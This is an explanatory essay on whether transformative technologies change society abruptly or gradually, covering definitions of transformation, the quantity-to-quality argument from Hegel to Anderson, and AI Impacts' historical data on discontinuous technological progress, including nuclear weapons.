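# Do Transformative Technologies Change Society Abruptly or Gradually?

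## What does it mean for a technology to change society in kind?

A socio-technical system is a set of people, institutions, rules, infrastructure and machines that work together to meet a need, such as transport or energy supply. Road transport includes vehicles, roads, driving tests, insurers, fuel stations, traffic courts and the habit of living some distance from work. The parts constrain one another. An engine that runs on a new fuel is of little use until someone sells the fuel, and few people will sell it until enough drivers own the engine. Researchers who study transitions in these systems trace many new arrangements to niches, which are protected settings where a technology can improve before it has to compete with the established one.

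Scholars disagree about what major technologies do to social systems. Some hold that a few technologies change a system in kind, so that afterwards people depend on different things, institutions do different work, and experience of the earlier period is a poor guide to the later one. The anthropologist Ernest Gellner took a similar view in 1964, describing Western history as a series of steps with marked discontinuities between periods. Others hold that technologies speed up or enlarge what was already going on. Every machine develops from earlier ones and its use spreads over decades, so a change that looks sudden in a textbook may consist of many small ones. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen has likewise stressed gradual, cumulative change in institutions.

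Researchers do not share a single definition of *transformation*. *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere*, a review of sustainability research, defines it as the capacity to create fundamentally new systems of interaction between people and their environment once the existing system has become untenable. That is a demanding standard, and few writers keep to it. Feola (2015), in *Societal transformation in response to global environmental change*, reviewed the literature and found that authors frequently use the word merely as a metaphor. Where they gave it a definite meaning, he found eight main concepts, which differed even on what system was being transformed.

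### Four claims behind one word

"Discontinuous" is also ambiguous. It can refer to at least four claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

A **jump in level** is a single change in a measured quantity that is far larger than its past trend predicted. Suppose the record speed for some class of vehicle has risen by 2 kilometres an hour each year, and a new model then raises it by 60, the equivalent of thirty years of progress at the earlier rate. This is a jump in level even if nobody ever buys the vehicle, because the term describes only the change in the record.

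A **break in trend** is a lasting change in how fast a quantity grows, with or without a jump in its level. Breaks are hard to see at the time. If an economy's growth rises from 1% to 2% a year, after one year the economy is only about 1% larger than it would otherwise have been, and errors in historical statistics could easily hide that gap. After seventy years, it is about twice as large as it would have been at 1% growth.

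A **regime change** is a change in the relations that govern a system, so that a model fitted to the earlier period fails in the later one. The model can be as simple as a rule of thumb. When horses pull the carts, a poor oat harvest makes freight more expensive, and a merchant who knows this can plan around it. Once engines replace the horses, the merchant's rule no longer works, even if freight costs the same as before.

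A **practically irreversible change** is one that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) give this definition in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* and regard this kind of irreversibility as the core of any transformation. They say "practically" because nobody can be sure a social change is irreversible in theory. They note that trying to eliminate electricity would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, because health care and trade now depend on it. Nuclear weapons changed the calculations of great powers in a way that no one can now reverse. The paper also mentions the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from an 1878 patent and is still on almost every desk, although many people think its layout is poor. Irreversibility alone can therefore matter little, since typists are stuck with QWERTY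 but society would be much the same with another layout.

Of these four claims, only the jump in level requires speed, and none is about depth of change as such. *Toward a Psychology of Social Change* sorts social changes by pace and effect, and one of its categories is slow events that lead to a gradual but profound transformation. Technological innovation is among the most cited examples of this category. People bought television sets without knowing how the sets would change their lives, and no rupture followed. They saw only in retrospect how many new behaviours had come with the purchase.

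### An S-curve without a jump

An example shows how much the claims can differ. Suppose that motor lorries replace horses for haulage in some country, and that the lorries' share of the traffic rises from 10% to 90% in 30 years. Suppose also that this share follows a logistic curve, the standard S-shape for the spread of a technology, which rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again as the last users convert.

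On a logistic curve, the odds of use (the share of users divided by the share of non-users) grow by a constant percentage each year. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% use and 9 to 1 at 90%, so they multiply by 81 over the 30 years. Their continuous growth rate, *k*, is therefore ln(81)/30, or about 0.146 a year. The share itself, *s*, grows at the rate *k* × *s* × (1 − *s*), which peaks at *k*/4, or about 3.7 percentage points a year, when *s* is one half. In the year after the lorries reach 10%, their share grows by only about 1.4 points, and going from 1% to 99% takes about 63 years.

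This curve has no jump in level. It also has no break in trend when plotted as the logarithm of the odds, which is a straight line throughout. A forecaster could have drawn that line through the early data and extended it.

Suppose a 10% rise in the price of oats makes horse haulage 3% more expensive and doesn't affect lorries, and that the two cost about the same to begin with. When lorries carry a tenth of the goods, the rise in oats adds about 2.7% to the average cost of freight. When they carry nine tenths, it adds 0.3%. A merchant who still relied on the earlier figure would overestimate the effect of a bad harvest ninefold and overlook the price of fuel, which now matters most. The relations that govern freight costs have changed, but only as fast as lorries replaced horses, so a regime change can be gradual.

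Whether the change is practically irreversible depends on what happened to the stables, breeders, farriers and pasture as the new technology spread, not on the adoption curve. If they are gone, a country that wanted its horses back would have to breed them and find people who knew how to work them.

Curves of the same shape can also describe changes that leave social relations as they were. A cheaper lorry might replace an older one along the same curve and change almost nothing else. Even a single technology can either preserve those relations or change them. *Imagining sustainable energy and mobility transitions*, a study of 38 visions of a low-carbon future, contrasts automated vehicles that make freight somewhat more efficient with automated vehicles that lead to a wholesale rebuilding of transport infrastructure and severely disrupt labour markets. Adoption figures could be the same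 in both futures.

### General-purpose technologies and the levels of transformation

Economists have mostly looked for deep change among general-purpose technologies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt a definition from the economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors, in which such a technology starts with much room for improvement and eventually becomes widely used, for many purposes and with many spillovers (effects on activities other than the one it was built for). Electricity is the standard example, since it made possible the light bulb, the telephone and the motor. Steam engines, semiconductors and computers also qualify. Some lists include the factory and mass production, which are more ways of organising work than machines.

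A technology can permanently change part of the world without being a general-purpose technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of nuclear weapons, which most people would agree transformed warfare, though hardly anyone counts them as general-purpose. They therefore distinguish between a change's *breadth*, the number of different aspects of life it reaches, and its *extremity*, its size relative to its period. They use these two dimensions to define three levels at which AI might transform society, all of which require practically irreversible change.

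| Level | Breadth | Extremity | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain or sector, such as warfare or education | Lasting change within that domain | Nuclear weapons in warfare |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | A pervasive rise in economic productivity is one key sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | As for the level above | Radical change in the measures of human progress and well-being, or the reversal of trends that had seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

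The levels describe a technology's *potential*, because nobody can be certain in advance what a system will do. One level also does not necessarily lead to the next. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether the lower levels usually come before the higher ones, and they point out that nuclear weapons did not lead, at least directly, to a broader transformation. If a radical transformation could happen without a lesser one first, governments would have to prepare for it without warning signs.

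Breadth and extremity should allow four combinations, but the table has only three levels because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone focus, for practical reasons, on cases in which the two rise together. Nuclear weapons fit that pattern badly, since their effect was narrow but, within its domain, about as extreme as any on record. The top level is also hard to compare with the others because its analogues are whole periods of history rather than single technologies like electricity or nuclear weapons. Historians do not agree, for example, that steam alone caused the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI might be an exception because it is less a single technology than a method that produces a cluster of them.

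Most people who forecast "transformative AI" have roughly the top level in mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term as AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose this comparison by asking what the most significant developments in history had been and whether AI could match them. He thought that two such transitions in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, were enough to show that a third was neither unprecedented nor impossible.

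Since "comparable" leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways. First, it can do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition. Second, it can do the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, at a similar cost. Third, it is itself the main driver, perhaps as an advanced form of surveillance or an autonomous weapon. He noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. For example, a system could meet the condition about jobs before any workplace had changed, because that condition concerns only what the system is able to do.

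Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation for which Karnofsky was writing, found that most people who read the short definition took it to mean something far smaller. To correct them, it published a chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On that chart, the transition after the industrial revolution is much larger than the Black Death, the two world wars, or the later "industrial revolutions" of business literature. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would call an AI system with effects on the scale of electricity's "transformative", but it would fall short of Karnofsky's definition.

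Both schemes grade changes by size, but neither explains how a technology that adds power, speed or computation, which are all matters of degree, could produce a different kind of society.

### From more to different

The best-known attempt at an explanation comes from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who held that a change in quantity becomes, at certain points, a change in quality. Karl Marx applied the idea to economics, and his collaborator Friedrich Engels defended it at length.

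1. Some quantity in a system can grow by small steps, each much like the last.
2. Beyond a certain value of that quantity, the parts of the system stand in different relations to one another.
3. A description that was adequate below that value fails above it, and an adequate one needs terms that the old one lacked.
4. A difference of that sort is a difference in kind.
5. Technologies enlarge quantities in society, such as output, speed of travel or the number of people who can reach one another, and some of these quantities behave in this way.

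It follows that a technology which only ever adds more of the same can change a society in kind.

The standard illustration of a change in kind is water, which Engels, in *Anti-Dühring* (1877), borrowed from Hegel. At normal pressure, water changes little as its temperature steadily rises or falls, until it boils at 100°C or freezes at 0°C. Engels also gave social examples, quoting Napoleon on fights between the Mamelukes, who were superb horsemen without discipline, and the French cavalry, who rode badly but kept formation. Two Mamelukes were more than a match for three Frenchmen, a hundred were equal to a hundred, and three hundred Frenchmen could generally beat three hundred Mamelukes. The riders were no more or less skilled in larger groups, but formation, which is a relation between riders, counted for more.

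In Marx's own example, a labourer works twelve hours a day, eight to cover his wages and four for his employer's profit. An employer with two labourers makes just enough to live as one of them does. To live twice as well and put half of the profit back into the business, he needs eight. At that point he is no longer just a small master who hires help, because he can accumulate. Marx reserved the word "capital" for sums of money large enough to be used in this way.

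Eugen Dühring, the philosopher whom Engels was attacking, called it comical to argue from a hazy Hegelian notion that money becomes capital by growing. Engels replied that Marx had first established the minimum sum from the economics and only then remarked that it was an instance of Hegel's law. This is a good reply, but if the law is a generalisation from cases, it cannot prove a new case. Somebody who wants to show that the railway or the computer changed society in kind has to find the turning value, or at least the altered relations, in the history of that technology, and cannot rely on the example of water.

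A century later, the physicist P. W. Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) gave the argument a much better scientific footing. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and work out the rest. His simplest example was the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. About 30 billion times a second, the nitrogen passes through the base and out the other side, turning the pyramid inside out. A similar molecule twice as heavy does this at a tenth of the rate, and a still heavier one has never been observed to do it at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, keeps its shape for good, so chemists can distinguish left-handed and right-handed forms. They therefore need the term "handedness" to describe sugar but not ammonia, although both obey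 the same laws.

Anderson argued that for very large collections of atoms, the change becomes mathematically sharp, and the whole is then "very different from the sum of its parts". But he wrote that there might well be no useful parallel between the way complexity appears in physics and the way it appears in cultures. He therefore doesn't directly support the premise that the argument about technology depends on, that some social quantities also have turning values. Support for that premise comes from social evidence and from models in which feedback between people produces a threshold.

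### Two objections

Anderson closed with a joke that contains the obvious objection to his own argument. Scott Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different from us, and Ernest Hemingway answers that yes, they have more money. On this objection, any supposed change in kind can be redescribed as a change in numbers, so calling it a change in kind adds nothing.

Some of Engels's examples can be treated this way. One he emphasized was the fatty acids, a series of compounds in which each member has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than the last. He wrote that each is a qualitatively different body. But the boiling points he listed for the first five rise in steps of about 20 degrees, from 100 to 118, 140, 162 and 175, and a chemist who had measured four of the acids could have roughly predicted the fifth. Similarly, a single equation containing the price of oats, the price of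 fuel and the share of each kind of haulage describes all thirty years of the change to lorries, with no change of regime.

The objection is right that numbers can capture a change in kind, but it doesn't follow that the idea of such a change adds nothing. Someone could write the equation for all thirty years only if they already knew that fuel would matter, and roughly how much. The merchant in the horse-drawn economy had no reason to put fuel into his rule, and hardly any lorries from which to estimate its effect. Similarly, physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold materials, for thirty years before anyone did so. A change that is easy to describe afterwards may be impossible to predict, and the practical worry about technology is about prediction. The objection does show, however, that a change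 is a change in kind only relative to some model fitted to what came before, so anyone who makes the claim should name the model.

The other objection is that the line between "more" and "different" depends on who draws it. The problem arises in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), which sorts possible futures into status quo trajectories, catastrophes, technological transformations, and expansion into space. The paper points out that "status quo" could mean continuity in the state of civilisation, in the trends of change, or in the trends of those trends. World population, for example, is rising, so its state is changing, and the rise is slowing, so its trend is changing too. If the slowdown is steady, population shows continuity only in the third sense.

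The status quo is harder to define over long periods. Baum and colleagues argue that ordinary trends in technology and resource use, compounded over centuries, probably lead to something very unlike the present, and that whether the result still counts as the status quo is "a matter of interpretation". They hold the same of the past, since one can argue either way about whether today's civilisation continues that of 1,000 years ago, or that of 30 years ago. For their own purposes, they openly define the status quo relative to current observers, who would have to find a future broadly recognisable in the attributes that matter. They add that which attributes matter depends partly on ethics.

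How damaging this is depends on the case. Water's boiling point doesn't depend on the observer. At 100°C, water keeps absorbing heat without getting warmer until it has boiled away. But alongside boiling points, Engels's *Dialectics of Nature* lists the minimum current that makes a wire glow, which does depend on human eyesight. A warm wire radiates at every temperature, and the "minimum" is the point at which people begin to see the glow. Anderson's molecules fall between these two cases. Whether a molecule has a fixed shape depends on how long one is prepared to wait for it to turn inside out, and for a large crystal the wait is so much longer than the age of the universe that the distinction doesn't matter in practice.

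Social changes could be of any of these sorts. For the lorries, the largest change from one year to the next is 3.7 points, the change from start to end is 80 points, and on a chart of the last ten thousand years the whole episode looks like a vertical line. "Abrupt" has no meaning here until we choose a timescale. The ninefold error in the merchant's rule depends less on the timescale. Observers can disagree about the year in which the rule stopped being useful, just as they can disagree about which lost hair makes a man bald, but they have to agree that it worked at the start and did not at the end.

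### Tests for a change in kind

What survives the objections is a narrower claim than Hegel's, and one that evidence can count against. Three tests follow from it.

*New variables are needed.* After a change in kind, an adequate account of the system has to include quantities that earlier accounts could leave out. These quantities must be needed to predict something people already cared about, because every invention brings some new quantity with it, if only the number of units sold. The price of fuel meets this test in the case of haulage, because merchants had long predicted the cost of freight and could no longer do so without it.

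*Old parameters fail out of sample.* "Out of sample" means on data not used to fit the model. An analyst estimates the model on the earlier period, freezes its coefficients, and tests how well it predicts the later one. The economic historian Joel Mokyr means this sort of failure when he calls the industrial revolution a "phase transition". Most models of society are poor, so some failure is expected. The analyst therefore also holds back some of the earlier years, and counts only a clear and lasting increase over the model's errors on those years. The increase has to last because temporary shocks can raise errors too. Wartime rationing, for example, breaks the ordinary relation between prices and purchases, but most of that relation returns when the rationing ends.

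*The change does not reverse.* The best evidence that a change is irreversible comes from occasions when its original cause weakens. If fuel doubled in price for several years and hauliers went back to horses, lorries would have been optional. If hauliers paid the higher price or went out of business, the system would have come to depend on lorries. Such occasions are rare for the technologies that matter most, because no country gives up electricity to test whether it can manage without it. Judgements of irreversibility therefore rely on thought experiments. They also depend on what people are able to change at the time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone themselves suggest that very advanced AI might undo inequalities left by colonialism that had long looked permanent.

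A change need not pass all three tests at the same time. Open Philanthropy suggests that the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to occur. An economist in 1810 who ran the first two tests on national statistics might well have found very little, but would have been wrong to conclude that nothing irreversible had happened. A change can also pass all three tests after a century of steady diffusion, so showing that it was abrupt requires separately measuring how far some quantity moved in a short time compared with its own past trend.

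## How often does a technology's performance jump?

AI Impacts, a research group, wanted to know whether AI was likely to advance abruptly, so it looked to older technologies for a baseline. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) compares 38 records of technological progress, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, with their past trends. The group last made substantial changes to the results in April 2020.

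### Counting a jump in years

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking friends and readers, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt shapes, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. For each suggestion they pursued, they needed a quantity that someone had recorded over time. A new cotton gin (a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton) might change the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or the number of workers injured, and one of these can change without the others. The researchers chose largely based on what data they could find. They did not finish investigating around fifty of the suggestions.

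For each point in a series, the researchers estimated the earlier rate of progress as the average rate between the previous point and an earlier one. They assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly had another shape, and in doubtful cases they leaned towards exponential. They also chose how far back to look. If a quantity was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, they might compare a new value in 1992 only with the rise since 1967. They did not change the trend after a single surprising point, but they generally started a new one after two in a row.

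Suppose a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year, then rose from 600 to 800 units in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years. For percentage growth, the calculation uses logarithms. If a quantity normally grows by a fraction *g* each year and then multiplies by *R* in *t* years, the jump is ln(*R*)/ln(1 + *g*) − *t* years. A quantity that had been growing at 1% a year and then doubled in one year would have jumped by about 69 years. If it had been growing at 10% a year, the jump would have been about 6 years.

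AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years' progress and called those of more than a century "large". One of the researchers also called a jump "robust" if they judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. This second check matters because many old records are sparse or noisy, so a point can easily be decades off the best-fitting line without being surprising.

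### Ten events

The 38 trends came from about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and fifteen contained at least one of more than a century. AI Impacts counted 88 jumps from 63 events, because one event can break several records. Only 20 of the 88 jumps were robust, and only 14, from ten events, were both robust and large.

| Event | Record | Size of jump (years) |
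|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by man-made means | 227 |
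| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

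The size of a jump depends on how the record is defined. Before 1858, messages between New York and London went by sea, which took more than a week on even the fastest ships. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by sea. The jump of 2,085 years is for a 140-character message. The cable also failed after about a month, and it was eight years before another one worked.

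Some celebrated advances do not appear in the table. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. Progress was so smooth that a point only four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stands out on the graph. The energy of particle accelerators also rose smoothly, as did the capacity of communication lines from 1840 to 2015. AI Impacts looked for the effect of penicillin on American deaths from syphilis and found no jump there either. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in labelling images in 2012, was also less than ten years ahead of its trend. But that trend consisted of two years of results from one competition, so it is weak evidence about image recognition over a longer period.

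### Late entrants and odd projects

Some of the ten jumps came from technologies that had improved gradually for years before they could compete for the record. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a jump. But an aeroplane could not compete for the Atlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By the time one could, in 1919, aeroplanes had become much faster, and the first to make the flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

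The ballistic missile is a purer example. It is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to move very fast to travel far enough. Grace calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' list of jumps, from 1945, flew at 288 knots, so any missile that crossed the ocean in the 1950s had to beat the record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone tracking progress in both rockets and aircraft could plausibly have predicted this jump, though neither trend would have suggested it on its own.

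When we measure a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, even a modest advance looks enormous if that rate was slow. The flight of 1919 improved on ships by a factor of four, and its jump was 351 years. The missile cut the journey from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, a factor of 35, but its jump was only about 500 years because aircraft had been getting faster much more quickly than ships ever did.

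Other jumps seem to have come more from someone's willingness to fund a project than from new knowledge. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace could tell, it existed because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be good. Its holds were never full, and it lost money for years. The German army wanted the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians. It could shell the city from 75 miles away, but with a small payload and poor accuracy. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. If so, the altitude record stayed flat for lack of interest and jumped once someone wanted such a gun, so we learn little from it about the pace of engineering.

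### Which records jump

AI Impacts sorted its records by what they describe. *Technical* records concern basic physical quantities, such as the intensity of light. *Product* records concern things people use, such as ships and bridges. *Industry* records cover a whole trade, such as the total number of books produced, and *societal* records cover society at large, such as deaths from a disease. AI Impacts also separated features from measures of performance. A feature, such as a ship's size, is desirable but far from a technology's whole purpose, while a measure of performance, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, comes close to that purpose.

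| Type of record | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps | Jumps of over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Product features account for most of the jumps, with 4.6 per trend against 0.7 for everything else. The difference is partly an artefact. Four of the series measure the height of structures and have between five and eight jumps each, and two measure the size of naval ships and have seventeen in total. These six series account for at least half of the 73 jumps, and one unusually tall tower can count in several of them. There were too few industry and societal records to compare. All five jumps among the "others" fell in a single series, apparently the one for books produced in Western Europe, for which AI Impacts also counts five. The figures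 in that series are fifty or a hundred years apart, so a ten-year departure from the trend means very little.

Counting the trends that had any large jump is safer. Eleven of the 16 product features had one, but none of the six measures of product performance did. If the eleven trends with jumps were distributed at random among the 22 product trends, the chance that none would be a performance measure is less than 1%. The evidence is weaker than this suggests because the series overlap. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* gives a simple explanation that fits the pattern. People search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are usually many small ones to find. Few people work constantly on a feature such as the weight of the world's heaviest ship.

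Jumps and sharp changes in the rate of progress also tend to occur together. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. The highest temperature of superconduction rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year from 1987. The Pyramid of Djoser was the first of five record-breaking pyramids built in about a century, the last of them 146.5 metres high. The land speed record is an example of a sharp change without a clear jump. Shortly after the first jet-propelled car, its growth increased from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour each year. But no single run was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the record's whole history.

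Grace calls the link between jumps and breaks a quick observation that needs checking. If the link holds, it matters more to a forecaster than the jumps themselves, because a jump would then be a warning of further fast progress.

### How far to trust the frequencies

Of the trends AI Impacts studied, 32% had at least one large and robust jump. People had suggested most of these trends because they looked abrupt, so the share can't be applied to technologies in general, and AI Impacts says its figures can serve only as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Even in this sample, a trend had a large and robust jump only about once in a thousand years, and such jumps contributed on average 14% of a trend's total progress.

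However, the researchers may have missed some jumps because they examined some trends only over short periods. Grace at first thought jumps were very rare, because so many suggested examples turned out to be smooth, but she changed her mind when the researchers found jumps where they had not been looking for them. She expected further work to correct many details but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events.

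The assumed shape of the trend can matter as much as the choice of cases. If we expect growth along a straight line or by a constant percentage, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876, and their displacement six times. But their growth was closer to hyperbolic, with the percentage rate itself rising as the ships got larger. Measured against a hyperbolic trend, neither series has a jump of more than ten years. The *Great Eastern*, which AI Impacts had to compare with these warships because it lacked a full record of civilian ships, falls from about 400 years ahead of the trend to 11 or 13.

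A curve that removes every past jump is useful only if it also works on data that nobody used to choose it. The hyperbola removes seventeen jumps from the navy's records, but it also implied that ships would reach unlimited size in the late 1860s. By many measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. Someone who trusted the curve would have been much more surprised by this than by any of the seventeen jumps.

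### Fifty technologies and a quarter of them

One way to avoid the selection problem is to start with a list made for another purpose. A commenter on Christiano, Ngo, Yudkowsky and colleagues' *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, the transcript of a debate about AI, did this with fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list, including ceramics, condoms, radar and the roller coaster. He judged that 19 plausibly had a discontinuity somewhere in their history, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the possible discontinuities as big, so 24% of the technologies may have had a big one.

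He judged each technology largely by reading its history, without measuring a data series, so his answers depend on which aspect of it caught his attention. He counts aviation as a big discontinuity because of the Wright brothers, but in AI Impacts' data on aeroplanes, the jumps come later. The airspeed record between 1903 and 1976 has only one jump of over ten years, which was 19 years in 1956, and the Atlantic crossing has its large jump in 1919. Petroleum is on the list of twelve because its use took off around 1850, but this describes adoption rather than performance, and the lorries in the earlier example spread quickly along a curve with no jump.

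Other commenters disputed particular entries. The survey listed the MOSFET, the type of transistor used in integrated circuits, as a possible big discontinuity. One reply pointed out that the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they later replaced. Another cited figures from the economist William Nordhaus showing that the growth of computing power per dollar hardly changed when the MOSFET appeared in 1959. A further objection was that the 24% is the frequency of a discontinuity at any time in a technology's development, so the chance of one at a particular moment, such as the arrival of AI with human-level abilities, would be much lower unless there was a special reason to expect it then.

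The survey probably has less selection bias than AI Impacts' collection but leaves much more room for personal judgement. Its rate is of the same order as AI Impacts' 32%, but the two rates count different things, so their agreement is weak evidence for either.

### Was the atomic bomb sudden?

The largest jump in AI Impacts' table came with the first nuclear weapons, though it disappears under another measure. Over roughly the previous thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice, which is one doubling every five centuries. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That is another eleven doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at that rate, using these rounded figures. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years from the underlying data, and over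 3,000 with other versions of the trend. A straight line through the rounded figures would give about three million years. The size in years is therefore almost arbitrary, but there is a jump under any reasonable trend line.

The price of an explosion, by contrast, does not seem to have fallen when the atomic bomb arrived. AI Impacts estimates that one early bomb cost about $335 million in 2014 money and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, which works out at about $16,800 a ton. If we include the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bomb, the average over the first nine bombs is about $111,000 a ton. A ton of actual TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. The comparison is rough, since the TNT figure leaves out the casing and everything else in a conventional bomb. Nuclear explosions did eventually become cheap, at $400 a ton according to a very approximate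 estimate for a recent American plan, but there are too few prices to show how steadily they fell.

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, gives two reasons for the leap in energy per weight. The first is that nuclear reactions involve vastly more energy than chemical ones. Compressed hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel she lists, holds 142 megajoules per kilogram and the poorest nuclear material about 580,000, with nothing in between. That gap alone would not guarantee a jump, because people could have started with very feeble nuclear devices and improved them, much as the first jet cars to beat piston-engined ones were only slightly faster. The second reason is that a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material to sustain itself, so, she argues, a feeble bomb was not available as a first step.

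A reader objected in the comments that small nuclear explosions are possible. The American Davy Crockett had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium would fizzle, blowing itself apart before releasing most of its energy. A reply defended part of Grace's argument by noting that even the Davy Crockett seemed comparable with other nuclear weapons in yield per weight, though not in total yield. We would need to know whether a weak device would have been much easier to build in 1945, and neither side could say. The gap in energy is the better-supported half of the explanation.

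Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes the advance in weapons between 1940 and 1945 from the moment when a single pile of uranium goes from almost inert to extremely reactive. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons are often thinking of the change in the pile, and the history of explosives isn't evidence about that.

Whether cost or power is the right measure depends on the question. AI Impacts suggests that cost-effectiveness should improve continuously if buyers care most about cost. But an air force that could destroy a city with one aircraft had a capability that a fleet carrying the same energy in TNT did not offer, however cheap the TNT was. With enough measures to choose from, a historian can make nearly any invention look smooth or abrupt. Choosing the measure in advance, based on the decisions people at the time were trying to make, helps avoid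 this.

It is harder to settle whether anyone could have foreseen the bomb from the record of other technologies. In the *Conversation*, Rob Bensinger and Rohin Shah argued about a thought experiment in which a reliable alien tells someone in 1800 that entirely new physics will one day make it possible to build bombs that can level cities. The question is how likely that person should think it is that the first such bomb will destroy the Earth.

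Bensinger argued that the history of ships and buildings is almost worthless for predicting a bomb's power, which depends on physics and not on what people regard as a large impact. Shah would start from how often comparable surprises have happened. If one technology in twenty had produced one, he would begin with a 5% probability and revise it as he learned more. He agreed that a detail like "entirely new physics" should change the estimate and makes past frequencies harder to use.

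They disagreed more about how much one has to know before setting base rates aside than about bombs. In 1800, nobody knew the relevant physics. By about 1939, physicists mostly thought a bomb was plausible, and from then on the energy in a uranium nucleus was a far better guide to how powerful explosives could become than a thousand years of gunpowder. Base rates are most useful to people who know little about the mechanism, but those people are also least able to tell whether their case is an exception.

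### New principles on smooth curves

Long before AI Impacts, management scholars described industries as moving through quiet periods broken by sudden advances. Park and Magee (2016) review this work in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*. The best-known studies are by Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson (1986 and 1990), who gave examples from cement, glass, airlines and microcomputers. They and several other writers described a discontinuity as an advantage in price or performance so great that no refinement of the old technology could match it. In Tushman and Anderson's cycle, a discontinuity ends a stable period, the industry settles on a new dominant design, and small improvements follow until the next discontinuity.

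Later studies by Magee and his colleagues tracked many technologies over long periods and found that performance improved exponentially in all of them. Park and Magee conclude that no known results show "statistically reliable discontinuities in performance", and they attribute the earlier examples largely to missing data. If a technology improves by 40% a year, its performance multiplies by 5.4 in five years. A historian with only one measurement from the start of that period and one from the end would see what looks like a fivefold leap, even if new versions had appeared every few months. One group of management scholars had defined a "game changer" as an improvement of five to ten times, which such a technology would reach through steady improvement.

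This objection is strong for fast-moving fields such as microcomputers. It is weaker where progress was slow, as with explosives. A few explosives missing from the data between 1940 and 1945 could not fill a gap of several thousandfold, and AI Impacts checked for any that might.

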